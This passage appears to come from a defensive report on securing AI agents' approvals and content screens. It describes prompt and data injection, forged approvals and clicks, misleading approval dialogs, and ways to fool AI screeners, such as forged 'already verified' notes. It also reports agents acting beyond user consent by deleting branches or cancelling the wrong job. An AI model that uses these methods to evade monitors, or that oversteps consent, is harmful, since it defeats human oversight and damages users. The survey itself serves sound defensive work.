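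In July the firm Manifold Security disclosed that other extensions could still start those tasks by simulating the user's click. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. By default the user must still approve the task before Claude reads anything, so the simulated click forges a request, not an approval. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs with no prompt. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that Anthropic's earlier patch had restricted what callers could request but not who could make requests.

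Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under a report from LayerX. The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version, found that the extension still accepted simulated clicks, and knew of no patch a week later. Manifold proposes rejecting clicks that come from scripts. Users can remove extensions they don't trust and turn off "Act without asking", which restores the approval step, but simulated clicks still work.

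Other companies' assistants have had the same kind of weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Forever Security demonstrated takeovers of assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude for Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, which an extension could alter. Google fixed its flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft in July.

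All these extension attacks on assistants were demonstrations, and they needed a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser. A company can reduce that risk by controlling which extensions its staff install. For large payments, it can also have the manager approve on a separate device, so that someone who controls the browser can't forge the approval with that alone.

### Real approvals stretched too far

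An agent doesn't need to forge an approval if it can find a real one and apply it to something else. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that Claude Code's action reviewer had failed to stop. In most cases, the reviewer had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code history, but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

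Anthropic doesn't say how many of these cases there were, and with only about nine misses in its published test, "most" may mean five or six. Still, they suggest that teaching a reviewer to recognise more kinds of danger would have prevented few of the misses. The reviewer needed to compare what the user had agreed to with everything the action would affect. It is already instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

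Borah reports a similar failure in Claude for Chrome. In a test with no attacker, the agent got approval for a plan listing the sites it expected to visit, then went to a site that wasn't on the list. Borah works for a company that sells agent security and gives no details of the test, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

Suppose the manager approves invoice 2291 for €12,400, and the supplier then sends the invoice agent a corrected version with the same number and a total of €14,200. Whether the correction is honest or fraudulent, the agent can find a recent approval, from the right person and in the right database, for what looks like the same bill. If it checks only whether invoice 2291 has an approval, it will pay an extra €1,800 that nobody approved.

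### False records that satisfy a precondition

Many rules allow an action once an earlier step is complete. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to pay once the goods have arrived. An attacker who can fake the record of that step doesn't need to forge the approval.

Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, illustrates this with a fictional travel agent that may issue a ticket only after a successful payment. The agent accepts a fabricated payment record and requests a ticket from the flight system, which issues it because it relies on the agent to check payments. Amit's remedy is for the flight system to look up the transaction in the payments database itself and refuse the ticket if it finds no payment, whatever the agent concluded. The example comes from a vendor of AI security products and includes no measurements, but the remedy doesn't depend on how often such an attack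 would work.

False data can also corrupt a legitimate action, as with the marketplace refund. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that the user intended but that goes to an attacker's bank account. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent is doing its assigned job would find nothing wrong.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents distinguish trusted facts from outsiders' text. A single record often holds both, as Bunq's transaction records do. In an email, for instance, the email system supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. A language model can mistake part of the body for a fact from the email system.

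The paper defines the attack by comparing what the model does with what it would have done if the planted text had been somewhere else. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the data that outsiders can write, and *A* the attacker's text, which always enters through *U*. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model acts as if *A* were part of *I*. Agent data injection succeeds when the model acts as if *A* were part of *T*:

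model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three consequences in real products. Claude for Chrome and two other web agents clicked a different button from the one they meant to. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because they took it for advice from a project's maintainer. The same three coding agents also accepted a malicious code change without examining it, because a false record indicated that they had already examined it. The last case is the clearest example of a false precondition, because the agent was wrong about its own earlier work. By default the coding agents asked the user before acting, but they justified the action with the same false information.

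To compare defences, the researchers ran 108 such attacks against an agent built on GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces that included email and banking. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence. Data injection succeeded about half the time when the agent had no added defence.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
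| Random, unpredictable labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A content screen detected none of the 108 attacks. A reviewer model allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person, giving the right reason only once. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and current models may do better. Still, a low success rate for planted instructions doesn't imply a low one for planted facts.

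Strict tracking stopped every attack because it follows the provenance of each value and blocks untrusted values from reaching sensitive actions. A less strict version let 23.1% of them through. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the provenance label when a model extracted a value from a tool's response. The system therefore has to keep the label attached at every step between the source and the action.

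OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser had resisted the false-button attack because it labels page elements unpredictably. Random labels are easy to add but stop only some attacks. Those that got past them mostly added a false item, such as an extra transaction in an account history, to a list that the agent processed as a whole.

### Approvals passed between agents

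An instruction can gain authority when one agent hands work to another. Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent why invoice 2291 is still unpaid. The agent decides that the best response is to pay it, and tells a subagent to do so. The subagent receives an order even though the employee only asked a question.

A reviewer that watches only the subagent can't tell whether the user or the main agent chose the task. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs a check when the main agent delegates the task, while the reviewer can still see that the user didn't choose it, and this check can block the handoff.

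A second check runs when the subagent finishes, because planted text may have taken it over while it worked. The reviewer goes through everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it still passes the results to the main agent, with a security warning attached. That may be enough when the subagent has only gathered information. But the warning comes too late if the subagent has already sent €12,400 to the wrong account, so a payment needs its own check before the money leaves.

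The invoice agent should also give its subagent an approval's reference number for the payment system to look up, rather than describe the approval in words. If the subagent is only told "The manager has approved this", it can't tell whether the invoice agent read that in the approvals database or in a supplier's email. The subagent's permissions should be no wider than the invoice agent's, and the record should keep the name of the person who made the original request, however many agents handle it.

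### Binding an approval to the exact action

The problems so far arise because a model decides from the text it reads whether an approval exists and what it covers. The remedy is to store approvals outside the model's context (all the text it reads) and have ordinary software compare each one with the action. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows.

1. The agent sends an approvals service the invoice number, the amount, the currency and the payee's account number.
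2. The service presents these values to the accounts manager in its own application, which the agent can't write to or operate.
3. If the manager agrees, the service stores the manager's identity, the exact values, an expiry time and a reference number.
4. The agent requests the payment and supplies the reference number. The payment system fetches the stored approval and pays only if every value matches, the manager may approve that amount, and the approval is unexpired and unused. It marks the approval as used in the same operation, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

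A forged line in an email now has no effect, even if the agent accepts it, because the payment system never reads the email. The corrected invoice for €14,200 doesn't match the approval for €12,400, so the manager has to review it again. A subagent can't pay anyone without a valid reference number, even if it has a confidently worded instruction.

Comparing the approval with the payment does not catch a wrong value that appears in both. If the agent copies an attacker's account number from an email and the manager approves it without noticing, the payment system will send the money to the attacker. The service should therefore take the account number from the supplier register, not from the agent. Preconditions should also be checked at their source. An approval can match the payment exactly and still be a mistake if the goods never arrived, so the payment system should look for the delivery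 in the warehouse's own records. Someone who can edit those records or the approvals database can still defeat the check.

Exact matching also takes work to build, and strict controls can stop an agent from doing its job. When Choi and colleagues tracked data through every kind of task, the completion rate was 36.5%. Applying exact matching only to payments and a few other serious actions would probably block far fewer tasks, because the agent could still read invoices and draft replies as before. The test didn't measure this narrower use.

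### When the request is vague

Exact matching works only when the approval specifies an exact action, and people's approvals often don't. If the manager tells the agent to "sort out the overdue invoices", the payment system has no amount or account to check the payment against. Software can establish that the manager wrote the message, but not whether the request covers an invoice that the company is disputing.

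In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent deleted branches after a user asked it to "clean up old branches", which may have meant only the copies on the user's own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both users had given a real instruction, but the agent guessed the most important detail, which was what to delete or cancel. Anthropic designed its reviewer to block actions based on such guesses.

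An agent can handle a vague request by turning it into a specific one. The invoice agent can look up the overdue invoices without changing anything and return a list with the amounts and registered accounts. The manager approves the list, and the service stores one approval for each payment. This works well for six invoices, but with sixty a day the manager will probably stop reading them, as the testers did with Claude Code's prompts.

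For routine work, the manager can instead approve a limit in advance. The agent might be allowed to pay any invoice under €5,000 that matches a purchase order and goes to a registered account, up to €20,000 a week until the end of the month. The payment system can enforce all of these conditions without interpreting anyone's words, and if the agent misjudges an invoice, the company knows the most it can lose in a week. The agent still can't determine from the limit whether the manager wants to pay a €3,000 invoice that the company is disputing. The payment system can hold the invoice automatically if the dispute appears in the company's records, but if only the manager knows about it, the agent has to ask.

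## Making approval dialogs show the real action

Matching every payment to a stored approval ensures that the company pays exactly what the accounts manager approved, but the manager may still have misunderstood the request. To understand it, the manager needs an accurate approval dialog and has to read it. Security researchers have found misleading dialogs in several popular coding agents, and in experiments people often approved harmful actions that were in plain view.

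### Dialogs that outsiders could influence

In September 2025 the security firm Checkmarx disclosed a weakness in Claude Code called "Lies-in-the-Loop". *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes a test in which a developer asked the agent to handle a problem report that a stranger had posted publicly. The stranger's text shaped the dialog in which Claude Code asked for permission to run a command. The visible part of the dialog described a harmless fix, while the dangerous command was out of sight. Approving the command ran the stranger's code, which only opened a calculator in this test.

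Every developer who tried the test approved the command. Checkmarx doesn't say how many developers tried it, and it notes that the attack didn't work on every run, so the result shows that the deception can succeed but doesn't show how often.

Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, published in December, reports that outsiders could also influence the one-line summary that Claude Code displays with a command, so a developer who read the summary instead of a long command was no safer. It also reports that Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding assistant, did not strip formatting codes from untrusted text. Such codes could let an outsider imitate parts of a dialog, but in the test they took effect only after the user had answered, too late to mislead them.

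Neither company treated the findings as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that users are responsible for reviewing the whole prompt, including the part they have to scroll up to see. Microsoft passed the finding to its engineers but closed the report in November 2025 without a fix, saying the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user and didn't reproduce reliably.

Checkmarx recommends stripping formatting from outside text, limiting the length of dialogs and writing the summary only after the rest of the dialog is complete. The summary can then describe the command that will run instead of the text that led up to it. Ordinary software should write the summary where possible, because a language model summarising the command also reads any text an attacker put there.

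### Dialogs that named the wrong file

A dialog can also mislead when nobody has tampered with its wording. *GhostApproval*, which the cloud security firm Wiz published in July 2026, concerns symbolic links. These are file names that lead to a different file, much like desktop shortcuts. A software project downloaded from a stranger can contain them. In Wiz's tests, six coding agents followed such a link and changed a file outside the project. The files at risk included the one that controls who can log in to the computer remotely.

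| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A dialog with the name of the project file | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
| Cursor | A preview of the edit under the name of the project file | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog with the name of the project file | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed in May |
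| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix |
| Augment | No dialog | Acknowledged the report, no fix |

Only three of the six products asked for approval before changing the file and showed the wrong name. Correcting the name would not have protected users of the other three, which changed the file before asking or never asked. Amazon's fix makes its software check where a link leads. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists no workaround, so users had to update.

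In the Claude Code test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the project file was really a configuration file for the user's command line, but the dialog displayed only the project file's name. A model better at detecting this wouldn't have helped, because the software that built the dialog was missing a step.

### Who is responsible for a misleading dialog

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because the user consents twice, first by confirming that they trust the project directory before a session starts, and then by approving the edit. Anthropic therefore considered malicious links inside a trusted directory to be outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against.

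Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the dialog names one file and the agent changes another, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz accepted that this is partly a question of design philosophy, and pointed out that Amazon, Google and Cursor all chose to fix the problem.

Anthropic has been consistent about who is responsible, since it gave Checkmarx much the same answer, but that has little bearing on whether the dialog works. Developers often open a stranger's project to find out what is in it, and Claude Code won't start until they trust the folder. If that trust covered everything the agent might do there, the later approval dialog would have no purpose. Anyone who relies on the dialog as a safety check needs it to be accurate, regardless of who is to blame when it isn't.

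Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

The February warning also covered only file writes made with Claude Code's editing tools, not those made through the shell. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) showed in May that approving what looked like an ordinary file copy could change the agent's own configuration and let an attacker's code run later. The attack affected Claude Code and coding agents from five other companies. In Claude Code 2.1.128, the copy went through the shell without a warning. Version 2.1.129 added several warnings, although for one configuration file the warning still named the link instead of the real file. Google and OpenAI declined the report because the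 user approves the copy. A company that relies on these dialogs should therefore test every tool its agent can use to write files.

### Whether people read an accurate dialog

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, while the action reviewer blocked 89%. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study mainly tested attention. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so adding a tester after the reviewer would have caught about 5% of what the reviewer missed.

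With so many testers, chance alone would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the setting resembles real work. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

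The comparison with the reviewer is fair in that both faced the same commands, but clearly dangerous commands are the kind a company builds its reviewer to catch. The reviewer missed 11% of these commands and 17% of the dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were.

The drop in refusals to about 5% after fifty or more prompts fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But Anthropic doesn't say how the research vendor chose when to plant the command. If the timing depended on how far a tester had got, the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

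Claude Code usage offers some evidence of approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users may also reject a plan because it is a poor solution, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage when a question concerns something they care about and comes at a natural pause. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

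Other experiments found people far more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time.

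Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long run of good ones. Real approval work is more like Anthropic's study because bad requests are rare, so a company shouldn't count on staff to spot them. Neither study shows how often an accounts manager would catch a false payment of €12,400 from the company's own account.

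### Building the dialog from the resolved action

The disclosures suggest a first design rule. Software should replace every link, nickname and abbreviation in the action that will run with the thing it refers to, and the dialog should be built from the result rather than from the agent's description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared the two using 15 language models as approvers. Each model judged the same requests both from the agent's description and from a card that separate software built from the tool call.

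The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. In one case, the user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused the card, which included it. The card would give a person the same information, but the experiment doesn't show how many people would notice it.

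The models refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the more accurate card, compared with none when they saw the description. In most of those refusals, the model objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of a real report. A company can avoid some such false alarms by displaying documents in the form the approver expects.

The agent's own explanation is best left out of the dialog. Kodathala and colleagues programmed a simulated approver to believe whatever the agent writes, so their result illustrates a risk and doesn't measure how people behave. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time when the dialog showed the explanation alongside accurate details, and 5% of the time without the explanation. Removing the explanation made almost no difference to the language models that acted as approvers, which suggests that approvers can do without it.

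### Showing the destination and the effect

An approval dialog can show the exact command without making clear what it will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but nothing in the request reveals that the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

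The researchers tested four dialogs on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
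| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect cut harmful approvals by a further eight percentage points compared with showing the log, but with only 20 people per dialog, the true difference could be zero. When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either dialog. Speed is part of the reason to state the effect, since people decided about five seconds faster without approving more harmful requests.

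Software has to work out an action's effect before a dialog can show it. The monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. For the rest, the dialog would have lacked the crucial fact. Some effects are also impossible to predict from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Uninformative dialogs contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports.

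When software can't determine an action's effect, the dialog should show that the effect is unknown. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a design by a researcher named Weng that marks such actions as uninspectable or high-risk. A blank space or a reassuring default would let the approver assume that nothing serious will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user could recover from a mistake.

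The dialog has to include every detail that could make the action harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who overlooks some differences, and 20% of attacks succeeded when the dialog showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed the whole action. The payee and amount may be nearly enough to judge a payment, but a similarly short summary of an email would leave out the text and the other recipients.

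### Asking before the change, and asking rarely

Windsurf's accept and reject buttons looked like a request for permission, but the agent had already changed the file by the time they appeared. An undo button can fix a bad edit to a draft, but it can't stop someone who has already used a new login. The software that carries out the action should therefore wait for the user's answer. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system that works this way.

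Dialogs that show more also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours, and few people would keep that up. Six would take just over three minutes, so a company that wants people to read requests carefully has to remove most of them first.

The best approval prompts to remove are those for actions that a fixed limit can make safe. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The invoice agent's standing limit for small payments to registered accounts also reduces prompts. An action reviewer can handle much of the remaining approval work, but Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

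People don't necessarily read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. However, the session was too short to test fatigue, and the two groups didn't see identical sets of prompts.

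The remaining dialogs need to stand out and be easy to check. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) put 303 people through realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they made it seem open about risks. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify. For a payment, the dialog could include a link that opens the supplier's register entry beside it.

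A compromised agent can also wear people down by repeatedly asking for approval. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven agent platforms they could measure limited these requests within a run. In their simulations, limits cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still high. After a few refusals, the system should stop the agent from asking and alert someone other than the approver.

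### A dialog before and after

Suppose the invoice agent has finished the November payments report and is about to save it in a folder called "Month-end". This is a shortcut to a folder the company shares with its auditors, who are supposed to receive the report. The action is harmless, but the manager can't tell that from the original dialog.

| Part of the dialog | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
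| Question | Complete the month-end filing? | Replace a file that two people outside the company can read? |
| File | The report | November payments.pdf, two pages, totals for 38 suppliers |
| Destination | Month-end | Finance drive, Audit, 2026, November |
| Effect | This is a routine step | Six accounts staff and two auditors will see the new version in place of the one from 1 December |
| Recovery | Not shown | Staff can restore the old version for 30 days, but can't recall copies that auditors have downloaded |
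| Timing | The agent has already saved the file | Nothing changes until the manager answers |
| Buttons | OK, Undo | Replace the file, Keep the old version |

The agent wrote the text in the "before" dialog. For the new dialog, the program that will save the file looks up the real folder, reads the drive's sharing settings and counts the suppliers in the document. The manager recognises the auditors and approves within seconds. If someone had redirected the shortcut to a public folder, the question at the top would have changed to show this. If the program couldn't read the sharing settings, the dialog would show "Readers unknown" and the file would stay where it was.

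The company may not need this dialog every month, because the manager could approve the report and the folder once for the year. The program would ask again only if the folder's readers changed or the report began to include bank details. The manager would have one fewer routine request to click through before reaching the €12,400 invoice.

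## Screening content that may be addressed to the screener

An accurate dialog protects only actions that a person reviews. Much of what the invoice agent reads never reaches a person, so the company relies on a content screen to catch hostile text in emails and attachments. But the screen has to read an email to judge it, so the sender can address the screen as well as the agent. For example, an attacker might write in an attachment that the security team has already cleared the file.

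In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) points out that a screening model reads its instructions and the suspect file as one run of text. The model therefore has the same weakness as the agent it protects.

An attacker can try to make the screen return a wrong verdict or no verdict at all. Many models have a separate safety filter that cuts off the reply when the input resembles forbidden material. Triggering that filter stops the screen from finishing its analysis. If the surrounding software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", it lets the file through. The invoice agent's screen fails open in this way.

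### Tool results that report a clean scan

Tool outputs can carry hostile content too. Suppose the invoice agent runs a malware scanner on an attachment and sees a clean result. The result could be false because the agent mistook a line in the attachment for the scanner's report, or because an attacker wrote the scanner.

Attackers have already published fake security tools. Xygeni's *AuditorTrap* describes 22 packages that one publisher placed on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, under the names of invented security organisations. Some included tools that AI agents could call, one of which was named as a search for leaked credentials. Eight of the packages stole credentials. Someone who controls a scanner can also make it report that everything is clean.

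A content screen is unlikely to catch a false clean result, which looks exactly like a true one. Safety rules in the agent's prompt don't solve this either, as Zheng and colleagues found with forged tool feedback. The company should choose the scanner itself and have ordinary software run it. That software can store the verdict with a fingerprint of the attachment (a short code computed from its contents) and check both before the agent opens it. A sentence claiming that a scan took place then has no effect, and an altered attachment won't match the stored fingerprint. Even a genuine clean result covers only what the scanner looks for, so a malware scanner won't detect a false bank account number.

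### Filters, classifiers and reasoning models

The screens that take the least computation are fixed filters, which look for particular phrases or features. Arguments in the text don't affect them, but attackers can disguise the text to avoid a match. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified 22 techniques that attackers use on real websites to build and hide planted instructions. Some of these techniques defeat simple phrase matching. Filters are more useful for detecting features that an attacker can't easily do without. In the malware that Cohen examined, one sign of the attack was that a package supposedly containing only type definitions ran a script on installation. For the invoice agent, a filter could flag any email containing text that a human reader wouldn't see.

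Trained classifiers score text by its resemblance to known attacks. They are fast, and *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) cites one that takes about 0.02 seconds per check, but their accuracy depends heavily on the material. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier on 1,000 web pages, half of which contained injections. The first version caught 93% of the attacks but, judging from its published precision, also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages. The second flagged only about 1% of the harmless pages but caught less than 3% of the attacks. The second version also caught 93% of the attacks in another benchmark and none in a third. A company therefore needs to test a classifier on its own invoices and emails rather than rely on its headline score.

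Reasoning models read the content alongside the user's task and check whether the two fit together. They can recognise that payment details belong in an invoice but a request for the company's customer list doesn't. They are also slower, taking roughly two to eight seconds per check in the designs below, and their reasoning can go wrong. In two failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the guard model noticed the planted instructions but later lost track of them and passed the page.

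### Four designs and their results

WebAgentGuard is a reasoning model that checks a page for prompt injections while a web agent chooses its next action. The guard and the agent both receive the user's instruction and the page, as a screenshot and as text. If the guard finds no injection, a gateway outside the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the gateway asks the user. The guard takes two to three seconds and the agent takes at least five, so the check adds little delay.

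*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action after the agent proposes it. The system uses a language model's attention weights (numbers that indicate how strongly each word influences the output) to find the three passages that most influenced the agent's choice. A monitor model then compares those passages with the task, the action and a written set of rules, so it has little to read even when the agent has read a great deal. Each check takes 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

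CourtGuard stages a debate. One model argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third decides.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Oracle that combines several checks. One model screens tool results before the agent reads them, while others examine user messages and any action that changes something. In systems with several agents, further rules govern which agents may communicate and about what. Each check can allow an event, send feedback to the agent, ask the user or block the event. If the checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies.

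| Design | Test data | Result on attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, larger version | 1,000 synthetic pages, half with injections | Detected 98.4% | 0% |
| WebAgentGuard, larger version | Pop-up attacks on popular websites | Detected 90.2% | About 8% |
| CourtGuard with Gemma 3 12B | 5,000 attack emails; 330 harmless prompts with suspicious words | Detected 73.8% | 26.4% |
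| CourtGuard with Llama 3.3 8B | Same | Detected 14.9% | 5.5% |
| CourtGuard with Phi-4-mini | Same | Detected 25.6% | 0.9% |
| AgentWatcher | 200 test cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks | Successful attacks fell from 22% to 1% or less | No rate given; completed tasks fell from 73% to 71% |
| MAS-Guard | Six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks | Successful attacks fell from 27–31% to 4–9% | No rate given; completed tasks fell by 0.5–1.6 percentage points |

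The results for the first two designs measure how often the screen recognised an attack, while those for AgentWatcher and MAS-Guard measure how often an attack succeeded, which also depends on the agent. The agents in the AgentDojo test resisted 78% of the attacks without a guard, so an attack success rate of 1% doesn't mean that AgentWatcher detected 99% of the attacks.

WebAgentGuard had no false alarms on synthetic pages like those Chen and colleagues used to train it, but its false alarm rate on popular websites was about 8%, judging by its published scores. If the errors are independent, the guard would raise at least one false alarm in more than 90% of tasks where the agent reads thirty harmless pages. Users would soon approve whatever the guard stopped out of habit.

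The debate in CourtGuard lowered false alarms but let many more attacks through. With Gemma, a single model caught 95.7% of the attack emails and wrongly flagged 41.5% of the harmless prompts. Adding the two advocates reduced both figures, and Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single model is generally the better detector. Part of the problem may be that the design always has one model look for reasons to think an attack is harmless.

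In MAS-Guard, the checks around each individual agent produced most of the benefit. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, these checks alone cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, while fixed rules about routes, formats and capabilities cut it only to 26.4%. Because the checks also review proposed actions, the experiment doesn't show how much screening tool results contributed. MAS-Guard also has an optional time limit, and if a check exceeds it, the event goes ahead. A company that sets a time limit should not let payments go ahead this way.

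Two of the papers tested text aimed at the guard. Chen and colleagues took web pages that already contained attacks and added an instruction addressed to the guard. Detection rose in seven of eight comparisons and fell in the other, from 93.7% to 90.2%. There is little reason for a legitimate page to contain text written for a guard, so such text often reveals the attack. When Wang and colleagues added a false claim that the content had already passed verification, 4% of attacks succeeded against AgentWatcher, compared with 21% when the agent had no defence. With the most effective message of this kind, 9% succeeded. These results are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues tried only one blunt instruction, and Wang and colleagues used a single set of code-completion tasks.

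### Anthropic's warning and a forged one

The screen in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe, adds a warning to the agent's context instead of blocking content, with instructions to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. An attack then has to get past the probe and also lead the agent to propose an action that passes the action reviewer, which never sees the tool outputs. Anthropic's description gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the probe.

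A false alarm does less harm with this design than with one that blocks the content, because the agent can still read it and carry on with the task. But the warning reaches the agent as text, in the same context as the material it describes. An outsider could forge a warning about a genuine purchase order, or a notice that the screen found nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agent would tell a real message from a forged one.

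A separate, authenticated channel would let the system confirm who sent a verdict. The screening program could put its verdict, along with a fingerprint of the item it examined, in a field that tool outputs can't write to. Ordinary software would need to check the sender and the fingerprint, because a language model can't reliably verify a digital signature by reading it. The agent would treat any text in an email that resembles a verdict as part of the email and handle it like any other unverified warning.

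This still depends on the agent to treat the two fields differently, and Choi and colleagues showed how easily models mistake outsiders' text for trusted data. WebAgentGuard avoids that dependence by sending its verdict to the gateway instead of the agent, so a forged verdict on a web page can't open the gateway even if the agent accepts it. The two approaches can work together, with the gateway blocking serious actions and a warning helping the agent choose a safer way to finish the task.

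Never sending the agent an "all clear" would also help. If the screen sends only warnings, the operator can tell the agent that any "all clear" it receives is fake. Authentication doesn't make a verdict correct, however, because an attacker's argument can mislead the screen into sending a wrong verdict through the authenticated channel.

### Text aimed at AI reviewers outside the laboratory

Malware writers have been addressing AI reviewers since at least 2025. In June of that year, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware prototype uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The prototype contained text aimed at AI models that analyse malicious code, but the text failed against both models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

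Koi Security found similar text, aimed at AI security scanners, in an npm package that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. Koi doesn't know whether the text ever fooled a scanner, but its own scanner flagged the package because of it. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads of the package, but developers can install a package without scanning it, so the download count doesn't show whether the text worked.

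Attackers have also targeted AI systems that review advertisements. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses whose page contained hidden text addressed to these systems. The page contained 24 separate attempts to influence them, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

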